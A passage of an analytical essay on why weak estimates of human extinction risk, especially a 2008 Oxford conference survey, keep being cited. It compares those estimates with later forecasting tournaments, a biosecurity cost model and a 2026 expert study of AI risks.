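The reports of a second question contradict each other. According to Egan, 42% said the potential catastrophe was overstated and 58% said it was not. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported that 42% agreed that AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% disagreed, which reverses the result. A "yes" to "is it overstated?" expresses less concern, so a reporter could easily have read it backwards. If Egan is right, most of the executives thought the danger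 was not exaggerated and most also thought AI could never destroy humanity, so at least 16% held both views. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind.

The organisers' own summary, the blog post *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), lists the importance of AI, regulation, transparency, jobs and the human element as key themes, but not the destruction of humanity.

Some outlets reported the poll well. Fortune (2023) gave the number of respondents, noted that the event was invitation-only, and included the 58% who were not worried. Three months later, another Fortune article (2023) rounded 42% up to "almost half" and omitted those details. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) presented the percentage as a number of people in its headline, and just below called them a "vast majority". Tsipursky, in *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential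 to Destroy Humanity*, placed the online meeting in the university's "hallowed halls".

Futurism and The Express Tribune both describe the executives as a diverse cross-section "of Fortune 500 companies", but CNN described them only as a cross-section of business. Like the "Civil Wars" error in citations of the Oxford survey, the shared addition suggests copying or a common source.

### Checks for any headline figure

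1. Decide whether the percentage is a probability or a share of people. If it is a share, find out what those people agreed to.
2. Turn shares back into people, using the number who answered that question and not the number who took the survey.
3. Find the question that produced the number, and compare its event, cause and deadline with those in the headline.
4. Look at the answers that people could choose, including whether they could say "later" or "I don't know".
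5. Write the opposite headline from the same answers. If "58% of chief executives say AI could never destroy humanity" sounds like news from a different poll, the original headline left out too much.
6. Look for a second summary, such as the mean beside the median, or the share who answered 0%.

Some headlines fail the second check because there was no poll. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, alongside estimates of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Axios gives a time frame only for Hubinger's estimate. The three men are also in the article because they are prominent and have named a number, so their rough agreement is little evidence of what other people in the field believe.

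## Why weak figures stay in use

People kept quoting the 2008 survey long after its faults were in print. Sandberg and Bostrom listed several of them in the report, and in 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the estimates unreliable in a journal article. In 2020, when announcing the database of published estimates, Michael Aird asked why people still referred to the survey so often. Aird bet that most readers of the announcement had already seen the survey's figures, and believed those figures had contributed to Aird's change of career.

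Aird at first thought the survey's figures stayed in use because the topic is important and there was little else to cite. Aird then found the appendix to the review by Beard, Rowe and Fox, which lists dozens of other estimates. Aird had seen the survey's numbers many times but had never seen most of the others.

### Scarcity

Beard and colleagues catalogued 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They concluded that people who study existential risk often repeat claims based on poorly executed methods even though more reliable estimates exist. One example is a 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, which is widely cited in the field although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. They also found several authors citing a probability of extinction from a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani, a Berkeley statistician. Pisani never published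 the paper, and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online. Their conclusion is an informed judgement, because they give examples rather than a count of citations.

The scarcity explanation still holds in a narrower form, because few estimates can be compared across hazards. Most of the 67 claims concern a single hazard, such as asteroids or solar storms, and they differ in deadline and in how bad the event must be. The 2008 survey covers several hazards as well as extinction overall, so it accounts for five numbered sources in the review. Someone who wants to compare pandemics, nuclear war and AI can take all the numbers from one table with one deadline. For AI, no better kind of evidence was available, since every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

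Several of the survey's users wanted a comparison, including Wikipedia's editors, Pamlin and Armstrong, and Noy and Uher. But Bostrom needed only an overall figure for his footnote, and other such figures were available, including one he had published in 2002.

### The need for a number

Some people use a figure they know is weak because their calculation needs a number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this because the value of preventing pandemics depends on how likely an extinction-level pandemic is. They already agreed with the criticism of the survey, so more of it would not have changed their decision to use it.

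Databases create the same pressure. *xrisk questions*, a data file of forecasts, contains entries copied from Aird's database, and each entry has a field for the probability of "yes". One entry is Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0–10% for AI, which the file stores as 0.05, with the original range in a separate text field. A program that reads only the probability will report 5%, a figure Pamlin and Armstrong never gave.

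The file also shows why caveats are harder to pass on than numbers. A probability has its own field, but a caveat has to go wherever there is room for text. Beard and colleagues think researchers leave out their uncertainty because others would find them less credible, and leave out their reasoning because others might find mistakes in it. That explains why so many estimates are published without warnings, but not why people repeat the 2008 survey, which had warnings directly under its table. Writers tended to drop the warnings only when they mentioned the figures again, so lost caveats explain why the figures came to look stronger than they were, but not why anyone chose them.

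Beard and colleagues also believe, though they offer no measurement of it, that people respond at least as well to overconfident results from a few "experts" as to large, careful surveys with openly stated uncertainty. If they are right, a research group gains little by running the more expensive survey.

### Copied references

A writer who finds a number in someone else's paper can copy the reference along with it without opening the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* (2003) estimates how common this is from misprints in citations of a famous physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one of them appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury reasoned that the repeats came from copying.

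They gave the first person to make each error the benefit of the doubt and assumed that this person had read the paper. The other 151 had copied. The share of readers is then

45 / 196 ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

A model that allows for new misprints made while copying lowers the estimate to 22%, and allowing for how misprints build up from a correct first citation lowers it to 17%. The final estimate was about 20%.

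The finding that four in five scientists do not read what they cite depends on an unusual definition of "reader". Simkin and Roychowdhury use the word for anyone who took the reference from the original paper or another trusted source, such as a well-used database. Critics objected that someone can read a paper and still copy the reference from another list to save time. In *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006), Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rule this out, but consider it simpler to assume that people who copy a reference have not read the paper.

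Earlier studies differ on how many citations are copied. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes one by Broadus, who looked at 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a paper whose title the book had misquoted. Only 34 of them (23%) repeated the book's error. Broadus assumed that anyone who copied did so from the book, so 23% is too low if some copied a correct version from elsewhere. Another study, by Hoerman and Nowicke, put the share of copied citations at 86%.

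A shared misprint in a citation can wrongly suggest that a writer didn't read the source. The false "Civil Wars" reference to the 2008 survey would suggest that Noy and Uher hadn't read the report, but they quoted figures from its table. Shared misprints are also weaker evidence of not reading than they were when people typed references by hand, because databases now fill in many reference lists automatically.

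Copying also gives an advantage to whatever people cited first. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked at about 24,000 papers in a physics journal, of which 44 had at least 500 citations. If citations had been random, a paper's chance of getting that many would have been about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. They then modelled scientists who pick three papers at random, cite them, and copy each of their references with a probability of one in four. In the model, about one paper in 600 passes 500 citations, or 40 in 24,000.

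The close match shows that a paper could become famous without being better than the rest. It doesn't show that this happened, because a model in which good papers attract more citations might fit just as well. But the match does make Aird's experience less surprising, because a survey with an early lead in citations can stay ahead of dozens of later estimates even if nobody compares them.

### How a belief grows without new evidence

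The most detailed study of the process comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and the 675 citations they used to support or question it, and classified each paper by whether it contained relevant data.

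Ten papers reported data on whether patients' muscle contained the protein in the way the belief required. Four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, although nobody had refuted the other six.

The claim spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. These reviews contained no new data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of paths grew 777-fold. Some authors also restated guesses as facts. One paper proposed that the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the protein comes first. Of the 37 citations for this point, nine led to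 papers that did not mention it.

Greenberg suggested that the belief might be an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of relying on what they know themselves. Following that view helps researchers who apply for grants, because a proposal needs a hypothesis that reviewers recognise. Greenberg obtained nine funded proposals and found biased or invented citations in eight.

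Some of Greenberg's findings also apply to catastrophe estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong's reference for unknown risks leads to a table with no row for them, which is what Greenberg calls a "dead end citation". The Stern Review's 0.1% began as an assumption and ended up in a list of estimates, much like the guess that became a fact. The main finding applies less well. Greenberg could show bias because there were ten sets of data and most authors ignored the same six. No experiment could contradict the survey's 19%, so the nearest equivalent to ignored data is a better estimate that writers leave out, perhaps because they have never heard of it.

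People can even leave out evidence they know well. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls citing three twin studies in talks for a year or two and forgetting a fourth with conflicting results, despite having worked with its authors.

Greenberg chose the muscle disease because the belief mattered to patients, so the study cannot show how common such distortion is. Measured error rates also vary too widely to assume a typical rate for citations of the 2008 survey. *MyCites* reports that 7.2% of 306 sampled ecology citations did not support the claim at all. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* found errors in 70% of the citations to one paper on folic acid and birth defects, compared with 12.3% for 19 other papers from the same laboratory.

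A much-quoted number can also have no traceable source. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"* reports that researchers who traced claims about how many physicians die by suicide could not identify a single primary source. Each chain of citations ended in a claim with no reference, a document that did not contain the claim, or a document they could not open. The 2008 survey is easier to check, since anyone can find the original and read it in ten minutes.

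### Corrections that need correcting

The correction of a weak figure can itself be poorly supported. One example is the popular story that spinach got its reputation for iron from a misplaced decimal point in the 1890s, which made its iron content look ten times too high. The researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal followed the references for this story and, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) reports, found it as full of errors and unsupported statements as the myth it was meant to correct. The writer most people relied on had given no documentation for it. An extract from Rekdal's article, posted as *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, mentions likelier causes of the old figures, such as contaminated samples or confusion between fresh and dried spinach.

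Rekdal describes a single case, chosen because it is a good story, but the same mechanism applies to the claim that the 2008 survey had only 13 participants. The claim is attractive as a correction because it is short, precise and damaging, but its known source is an appendix that gets the survey's deadline wrong. Someone who repeats it without checking is making the same mistake as those who repeated the 19% figure.

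Nobody has the job of correcting the survey. The institute published it outside a journal, so no editor can attach a notice, and the institute itself closed in 2024. Aird's database is the obvious place to look for alternatives, but Aird last updated it on 1 May 2023, and a note at the top invites someone else to make an improved version.

A formal withdrawal might achieve little. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* reports that several studies in biomedicine and psychology have found that authors keep citing papers favourably after journals retract them. Withdrawal would also be the wrong remedy because, as far as anyone knows, Sandberg and Bostrom reported their participants' answers correctly. The fault lies in how other people have used those answers.

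### A small field with few funders

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) offers a social explanation for weak methods in the study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge when they wrote it. They describe a small field concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose best-known books share a moral outlook and whose money comes disproportionately from a few very rich donors. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had received over $14 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They argue that a group whose members think in more varied ways would judge more accurately.

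According to the argument, people in a small field see the same survey figures because they read the same works. They may also hesitate to criticise figures that colleagues and funders rely on.

Cremer gave evidence for the second part in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Others agreed with the criticisms in private but did not want their names attached to them. Cremer added that the authors did not know whether the fears about funders were justified.

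Several grantmakers replied that these fears were unjustified. One wrote that such criticism would not count against its authors or their institutions, and another that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Two offered to fund more work of this kind. These promises were made publicly and under scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of how funders behave in private. Even if the fears are mistaken, they can keep people quiet as effectively as justified ones.

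Another commenter thought that the paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued, saying that it covered too much, asserted more than it showed and ignored known replies to its objections. The commenter wrote that a field is unhealthy if it cuts off funding for criticism, unless the criticism is bad. Someone else replied that this leaves funders to decide which criticism is bad, which is the power Cremer and Kemp object to.

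The 2008 survey's figures seem to have stayed in use more because people in the field read the same sources than because they feared losing grants if they criticized it. Many of the estimates that Beard and colleagues catalogued came from researchers outside the field, which would explain why Aird, who worked inside it, had not seen them. Fear is a weaker explanation because the survey's bluntest critics came from inside the field, and one of them, Snyder-Beattie, worked at the institute that had run it. Economists and Wikipedia editors, who had no such grants to lose, also repeated its figures.

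Cremer and Kemp show how hard it is to do without a number. They doubt that anyone can evaluate the accuracy of Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe. Later in the same paper, they quote it alongside higher estimates to show how much of the risk scholars attribute to new technology, without repeating their doubt.

### Famous names and striking numbers

Readers cannot check a probability of extinction, so they may judge it by its source, and an Oxford institute is an impressive one. Wikipedia's shorter mentions of the survey fit this explanation, since the editors kept the institute's name and dropped the conference. But the same institute also polled its Winter Intelligence conference in 2011. If the institute's name were enough to keep a figure in use, writers would quote that poll about as often, allowing for its different subject. Nobody seems to have counted how often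 each poll is quoted.

A well-known person's name may be even more persuasive. Beard and colleagues observe that it often appears easier to get people to agree with one well-known individual than with a combined judgement of many people that includes that individual's view.

Advocates have a reason to prefer large numbers, since 19% is more useful than 2% to someone raising money to prevent extinction. Several of the headlines about AI researchers fit this pattern, because the writers chose the question with the higher median. The 2008 survey fits it less well, because more alarming figures were already available, including Bostrom's own 2002 estimate of at least 25% for existential catastrophe. Pamlin and Armstrong, writing for a foundation that wants the world to take these risks seriously, published figures for synthetic biology and nanotechnology hundreds of times lower than the survey's.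 Advocates can also have a reason to sound moderate. Beard and colleagues note that Martin Hellman openly selected evidence for his estimate of the risk of nuclear war so as not to seem "alarmist".

### Toby Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, a philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Aird predicted that people would repeat Ord's estimates, perhaps for another dozen years, as they had repeated those from the 2008 survey.

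The first part of the prediction came true quickly. By the end of 2021, Cremer and Kemp wrote that the press had widely reported the figure and that journalists had repeatedly mistaken it for a probability of extinction. This mistake is the reverse of Bostrom's slip in 2012 and is more serious because it exaggerates the risk of extinction. Cremer and Kemp are critics of Ord and give no count of articles, but the error they describe is easy to recognise. The second part of the prediction can't be judged yet, because the dozen years run until about 2032.

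Ord's figure, unlike the other, is one person's considered judgement. He explains his reasons in a book, so a writer who has read it and quotes one in six is not being careless. But according to Cremer and Kemp, Ord's estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, so someone who quotes both Ord and such a survey may be counting some of the same opinions twice.

Ord's total of one in six, or about 16.7%, is close enough to the survey's 19% that the survey may have anchored it. Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's. But Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, ten times lower than the survey's median, even though he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is a wider category than extinction. If the survey had influenced him strongly enough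 to fix his total, it should have affected his nuclear estimate too. Anchoring also explains only why later estimates might resemble the first, not why people still cite the first.

Ord's book also helps test the scarcity explanation. It contains a table of comparable estimates for many hazards, which almost no source except the 2008 survey had provided before. If writers used the survey only because they had no alternative, they should have stopped after the book appeared in 2020. But Wikipedia's editors still listed the survey in October 2021, and Noy and Uher cited it in 2022. Habit and copying fit these cases better than scarcity does, though two documents are too few to establish a trend, and Noy and Uher may have started their research before they could have known of the book.

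### What would settle it

The evidence so far suggests that the survey stayed in use because it came early and put many hazards in one table, which made it useful to people who needed a comparison or an input. Later, people found it because others had cited it. There is less evidence in this case that funding or a preference for striking numbers kept it in use, and the effect of the institute's name is untested. These conclusions rest on a handful of documents that are easy to find because they name the survey.

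A coded sample of citations would be much better evidence. Researchers would draw citations of the survey at random and have two people independently record how each writer used it. They would do the same for some of the neglected estimates in the review by Beard and colleagues, because the survey's citations alone cannot show why writers passed over the alternatives. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, a vocabulary for publishing citations in machine-readable form, could help others reuse the result.

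| Explanation | What the sample should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Comparable estimates are scarce | Writers who compare hazards cite the survey most, and use falls after Ord's book |
| Calculations need an input | Many citations are in models or budgets |
| The first number anchors later ones | People who cite the survey give estimates closer to it than people who don't |
| The institute's name lends authority | Writers name the institute and omit the conference; its other polls are also popular |
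| Numbers are easier to repeat than caveats | Warnings are rarest in short passages and second mentions |
| Writers copy references unread | Errors and odd phrases recur in clusters |
| Advocates prefer striking numbers | Campaigners quote higher figures than other writers do |
| Nobody withdraws a survey | Use does not fall after the published criticism of 2017 and 2020 |
| The field is small and jointly funded | Insiders cite fewer outside estimates and criticise the survey less than outsiders do |

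With 200 citations, the researchers could estimate the share that includes a warning to within about 7 percentage points. If they compared 100 citations from before Ord's book with 100 from after it, they could not tell a difference smaller than about 14 points from chance.

Several of the explanations could be true together, and researchers can't tell from a sample of documents what a writer was thinking. An experiment would be a better way to test whether the institute's name makes people more likely to trust and quote the figure. Researchers could tell one group that the 19% came from "an Oxford research institute" and another that it came from "people at a conference", then ask both groups how much they trust it and whether they would quote it.

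## Deciding whether a weak figure can be used, and what to compare it with

A faulty figure can still be good enough for some purposes. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses for the probability of a catastrophe (prediction, setting priorities and coordination), and each needs a different degree of accuracy.

Prediction requires the most accurate figure. A government that weighs the cost of a vaccine programme against the deaths it would prevent has to multiply those deaths by the probability of the catastrophe, so a probability ten times too high makes the programme look ten times as valuable. Someone setting priorities often needs only the right order, for example knowing that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones. For coordination, groups only need to agree on a figure. They can adopt a placeholder so that other work can proceed, or settle on an upper limit that nobody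 disputes, even an extreme one.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie ran the same calculation with the 2008 survey's medians for pandemics and with two alternatives. The comparison shows that a figure can be adequate for one use and useless for another.

### The biosecurity calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know what it would cost to save a year of life by bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They put the price at $250 billion for a century of protection, and assumed that this would remove 1% of the risk of extinction by disease. Their formula is

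cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R),

where C is the cost, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the life-years lost in each event and R is the share of the risk removed. For extinction they set L at about 10¹⁶, which is 10 billion people living for another 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. The survey's median of 2% for an engineered pandemic then gives

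$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125,

or about 12 cents for a year of life. The median of 0.05% for a natural pandemic gives $5.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second model starts from a risk assessment of research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which put the chance that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover research in other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or permanent collapse. This puts the risk of such an outcome at between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year.

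To compare the survey with this model, convert its 2% over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 into an annual risk:

1 − 0.98^(1/92) ≈ 0.00022, or 2.2 in 10,000.

The survey's figure is about 270 to 14,000 times higher than the model's. A third model, which extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, gives an annual risk of 0.5 to 1.4 in a million.

| Source of the risk estimate | Cost per life-year, counting all future generations | With a 1% discount rate | With a 5% discount rate |
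|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.125–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Past wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |
| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |

By the same method, preventing biological attacks that kill up to 100,000 people costs at least $250,000 per life-year saved. If future generations count fully, reducing extinction risk is more than 100 times as cost-effective in every row of the table. It would remain the priority even if the survey's estimate were 14,000 times too high, so reaching that conclusion doesn't require the survey.

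Millett and Snyder-Beattie took $100,000 per year of healthy life as a reasonable price for health care in rich countries. With discounting, only the survey's figures are below that. A health minister who discounts the future would therefore fund the programme based on one conference questionnaire but reject it based on either of the other models. Discounting also makes it uncertain whether the programme should take priority over preventing smaller attacks, because the discounted range for pathogen research overlaps with the cost of preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands.

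Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued for more investment against the worst biological risks, but they were suitably cautious and wanted further assessment funded before anyone committed large sums "on the basis of unreliable evidence".

They also wrote that the programme is worthwhile, even for people concerned only with the near term, if the risk is above 0.0001 (100 in a million) per year. Their own results give a much lower break-even point. At a 5% discount rate, the programme costs $1,300 per life-year if the risk is 2% a century, and $100,000 if the risk is 77 times smaller, at 0.026% a century or about 2.6 in a million a year. They may have meant 0.0001 per century, or 1 in a million a year, which is much closer. The error matters because the survey's median for natural pandemics, about 5 in a million a year, is above the corrected threshold but far below the printed one.

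### Where the survey and the model disagree

The lower estimate isn't necessarily the better one. The pathogen model covers only one source of engineered pandemics, and it too relies on a guess, the 1 in 10,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately conservative. If they had chosen 1 in 100, the top of the model's range would be 8 in 100,000 a year, within a factor of three of the survey's estimate.

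Seth Baum, a risk researcher who replied to the 2020 review by Beard, Rowe and Fox, recommends splitting such estimates into two parts: the probability that an event occurs, and the probability that it is severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe if it does. The pathogen model has this form. The 2008 survey doesn't, but its columns allow a rough reconstruction:

| | Pathogen model | 2008 survey |
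|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a large engineered pandemic | 0.016%–0.8% | About 0.39% (from 30% before 2100 for at least a million deaths) |
| Chance that such a pandemic ends in extinction | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 15 (2% divided by 30%) |

Dividing one median by another is only approximate, since the two may reflect different people's answers, and the model also counts permanent collapse. But the gap is far too large for these problems to explain. The respondents' estimate of how often large engineered pandemics will happen roughly matches the model's, and almost all of the difference is in how often one would kill everybody. Arguing about whether 2% is too high would not have identified that question, which a biologist could study, for instance by examining how diseases have driven other species extinct.

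A high risk estimate can also undermine the calculation that uses it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring background risk, the danger that remains whatever the programme achieves, among the common errors in such calculations. The biosecurity calculation assumes that if humanity avoids extinction this century, it will last another 1.6 million years. If the survey's estimate of 2.2 in 10,000 applied every year, humanity could expect to last only about 4,500 years. Preventing extinction this century would then save far fewer life-years, and the cost of each would rise from 12 cents to about $25.

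Under that assumption, the size of the risk almost cancels out. Doubling the risk doubles the benefit of removing 1% of it, but halves the future people would be saving. Someone who expects the danger to pass within a century or two can reject this argument, but then the result depends on that expectation at least as much as on the survey.

### The case for and against guessing

There is still reason to put numbers on human extinction, since the comparison above was possible only because both sources gave them. Two people who call extinction "a serious possibility" may disagree by a factor of a thousand without noticing, and neither can find out which step of the other's reasoning is wrong. Granger Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) also discusses the inadequacy of describing uncertainty only in words.

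Rowe and Beard argue that a mistaken or overconfident estimate can lead to a worse outcome than no estimate, especially if it repeats existing biases. They are responding to the argument that any number is better than none because researchers can improve it later. They also note that the charity evaluator GiveWell prefers less quantified methods where uncertainty is high.

A range avoids some false precision, but policymakers and journalists often reduce it to its midpoint or one of its ends. Others take its width to mean that so little is known that they can ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard, who cite an estimate, made with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%, think a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention. That is sensible when the limit comes from evidence, as it does for climate change,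 where decades of research have failed to rule out the worst cases. It is a poor rule for opinion polls, because one alarmed respondent can raise the upper limit as far as they like.

The other objection is that quick guesses displace slower work. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as "a low-cost, low-effort alternative to conducting serious research and analysis", and says researchers should use it only after drawing on the best available research, and only if that is not enough for a decision that cannot wait. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014) also defines elicitation as requiring "carefully reasoned judgments from experts" about something in their own field. The Oxford questionnaire met few of these conditions, and Sandberg and Bostrom's report mentions no decision that depended on the answers.

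The evidence that guesses displace research is weaker. Beard and colleagues found that weak figures compete with good ones for attention, but that doesn't show that anyone cancelled a study because a poll had already supplied a number.

Baum found that among the ten methods in the review, those that are easier to use tend to give worse results. He also argued that decisions only sometimes require a probability, and that analysts should start from a real choice about managing a risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but replied that the field's methods were still poor enough that it could easily improve both. They also stressed that the right kind of claim depends on its context. The two sides agree on most of this and differ mainly on how much the field can improve with little effort. Two much larger projects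 since then give some idea of what extra effort achieves.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 59 questions about long-run dangers to humanity, many of which had shorter-range versions. Each person first made forecasts alone, then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute later merged the teams so that the two groups could try to persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study that relies on the results, describes these stages.

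The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | 2008 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% | Not asked |
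| Human extinction | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) | 5% (superintelligent AI) |
| Extinction caused by a pathogen | 0.012% | 1.01% (seven biorisk specialists) | 2.05% (two medians added) |

The 2008 median for extinction is about three times the experts' figure and 19 times the superforecasters'. Part of the difference may come from when each group answered or from the definitions used. Anyone who wants a single number for extinction has to choose among three very different figures.

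The order of nuclear and biological risks also changed. AI had the highest or joint-highest median extinction estimate among the named causes in 2008, and it was above both of these risks in the tournament. But the Oxford respondents put engineered pandemics (2%) above nuclear war (1%), while the superforecasters put nuclear war (0.074%) above engineered pathogens (0.01%). Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that every group ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war. A funder choosing between preventing pandemics and preventing nuclear war would therefore get opposite rankings from the 2008 table and the tournament.

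The last row of the table comes from a comparison that Williams published. The 2.05% is the sum of the survey's medians for engineered and natural pandemics, and the extra digits make a straw poll look precise. The comparison also lists Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% as a separate estimate, although they named the survey as one of their sources.

Better procedures did not solve the problem of who takes part. The institute recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to participants quoting the report, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Of the 14 biorisk specialists who started, eight were graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey, fewer than reportedly filled in the Oxford questionnaire.

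The two sides also did not converge. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. In support of the second explanation, they found that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated how worried others were. These people also made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, the only range where accuracy feedback was likely to embarrass them.

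Some participants blamed the format instead. In comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, and by then the original reasoning had faded. Another said they had never changed anyone's mind in a written comment thread and would have preferred calls. Both explanations could be right, and a tournament with live discussion would help to separate them.

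The written arguments may be more useful than the medians. Teams commonly estimated that events in which pathogens killed more than 1% of humanity within five years had historically occurred at a rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued, the probability of such an event by 2100 would be 20–24%. Most forecasters gave lower probabilities because they thought vaccines and surveillance had reduced the danger. A reader who disagrees can change the historical rate or the reduction for vaccines and surveillance, but can't do either with the Oxford median.

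### Checking the forecasters against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions with what happened. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change.

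Forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

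The specialists' higher estimates of the danger from AI are not necessarily closer to the truth, because people can be right about how fast a technology will improve and wrong about what it will do. Across all the resolved questions, the institute found no significant correlation between short-range accuracy and views on long-run risk, so the scores don't help anyone choose between 1% and 6%. The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

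The median of the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than the simple trend. This supports using medians, but only for the kind of question the researchers could score. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* shows a reasonable way to use such results. It calls the tournament the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophe but acknowledges that the forecasts may be wrong. It uses both groups' estimates throughout its analysis instead of averaging them.

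### The 2026 Delphi study

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed many more specialists, but only about AI. It ran three Delphi rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. About four in five completed all three rounds.

The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each one, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, which let them express uncertainty. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

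Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With them, that estimate fell to about 12%, and every risk remained at 5% or more.

These percentages are far higher than the tournament's, largely because Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold for "catastrophe". They included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and its forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about extinction, so their percentages can't replace the 19%.

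They also warn readers not to combine the 18 risks. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same event would trigger them all, that chance could be close to the highest single figure, 21.5%. The experts never estimated the overall risk, which depends on how closely the individual risks are connected.

The study has a selection problem too. Of the 826 people whose replies could be tracked, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than AI experts in general. Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so some averages come from as few as 34 people, who may be especially concerned about their own subject. After repeated rounds, participants still disagreed widely about how likely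 the worst outcomes were.

Even this careful study repeats a partial figure. Its introduction reports that the tournament's forecasters gave "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was one-eighth of that.

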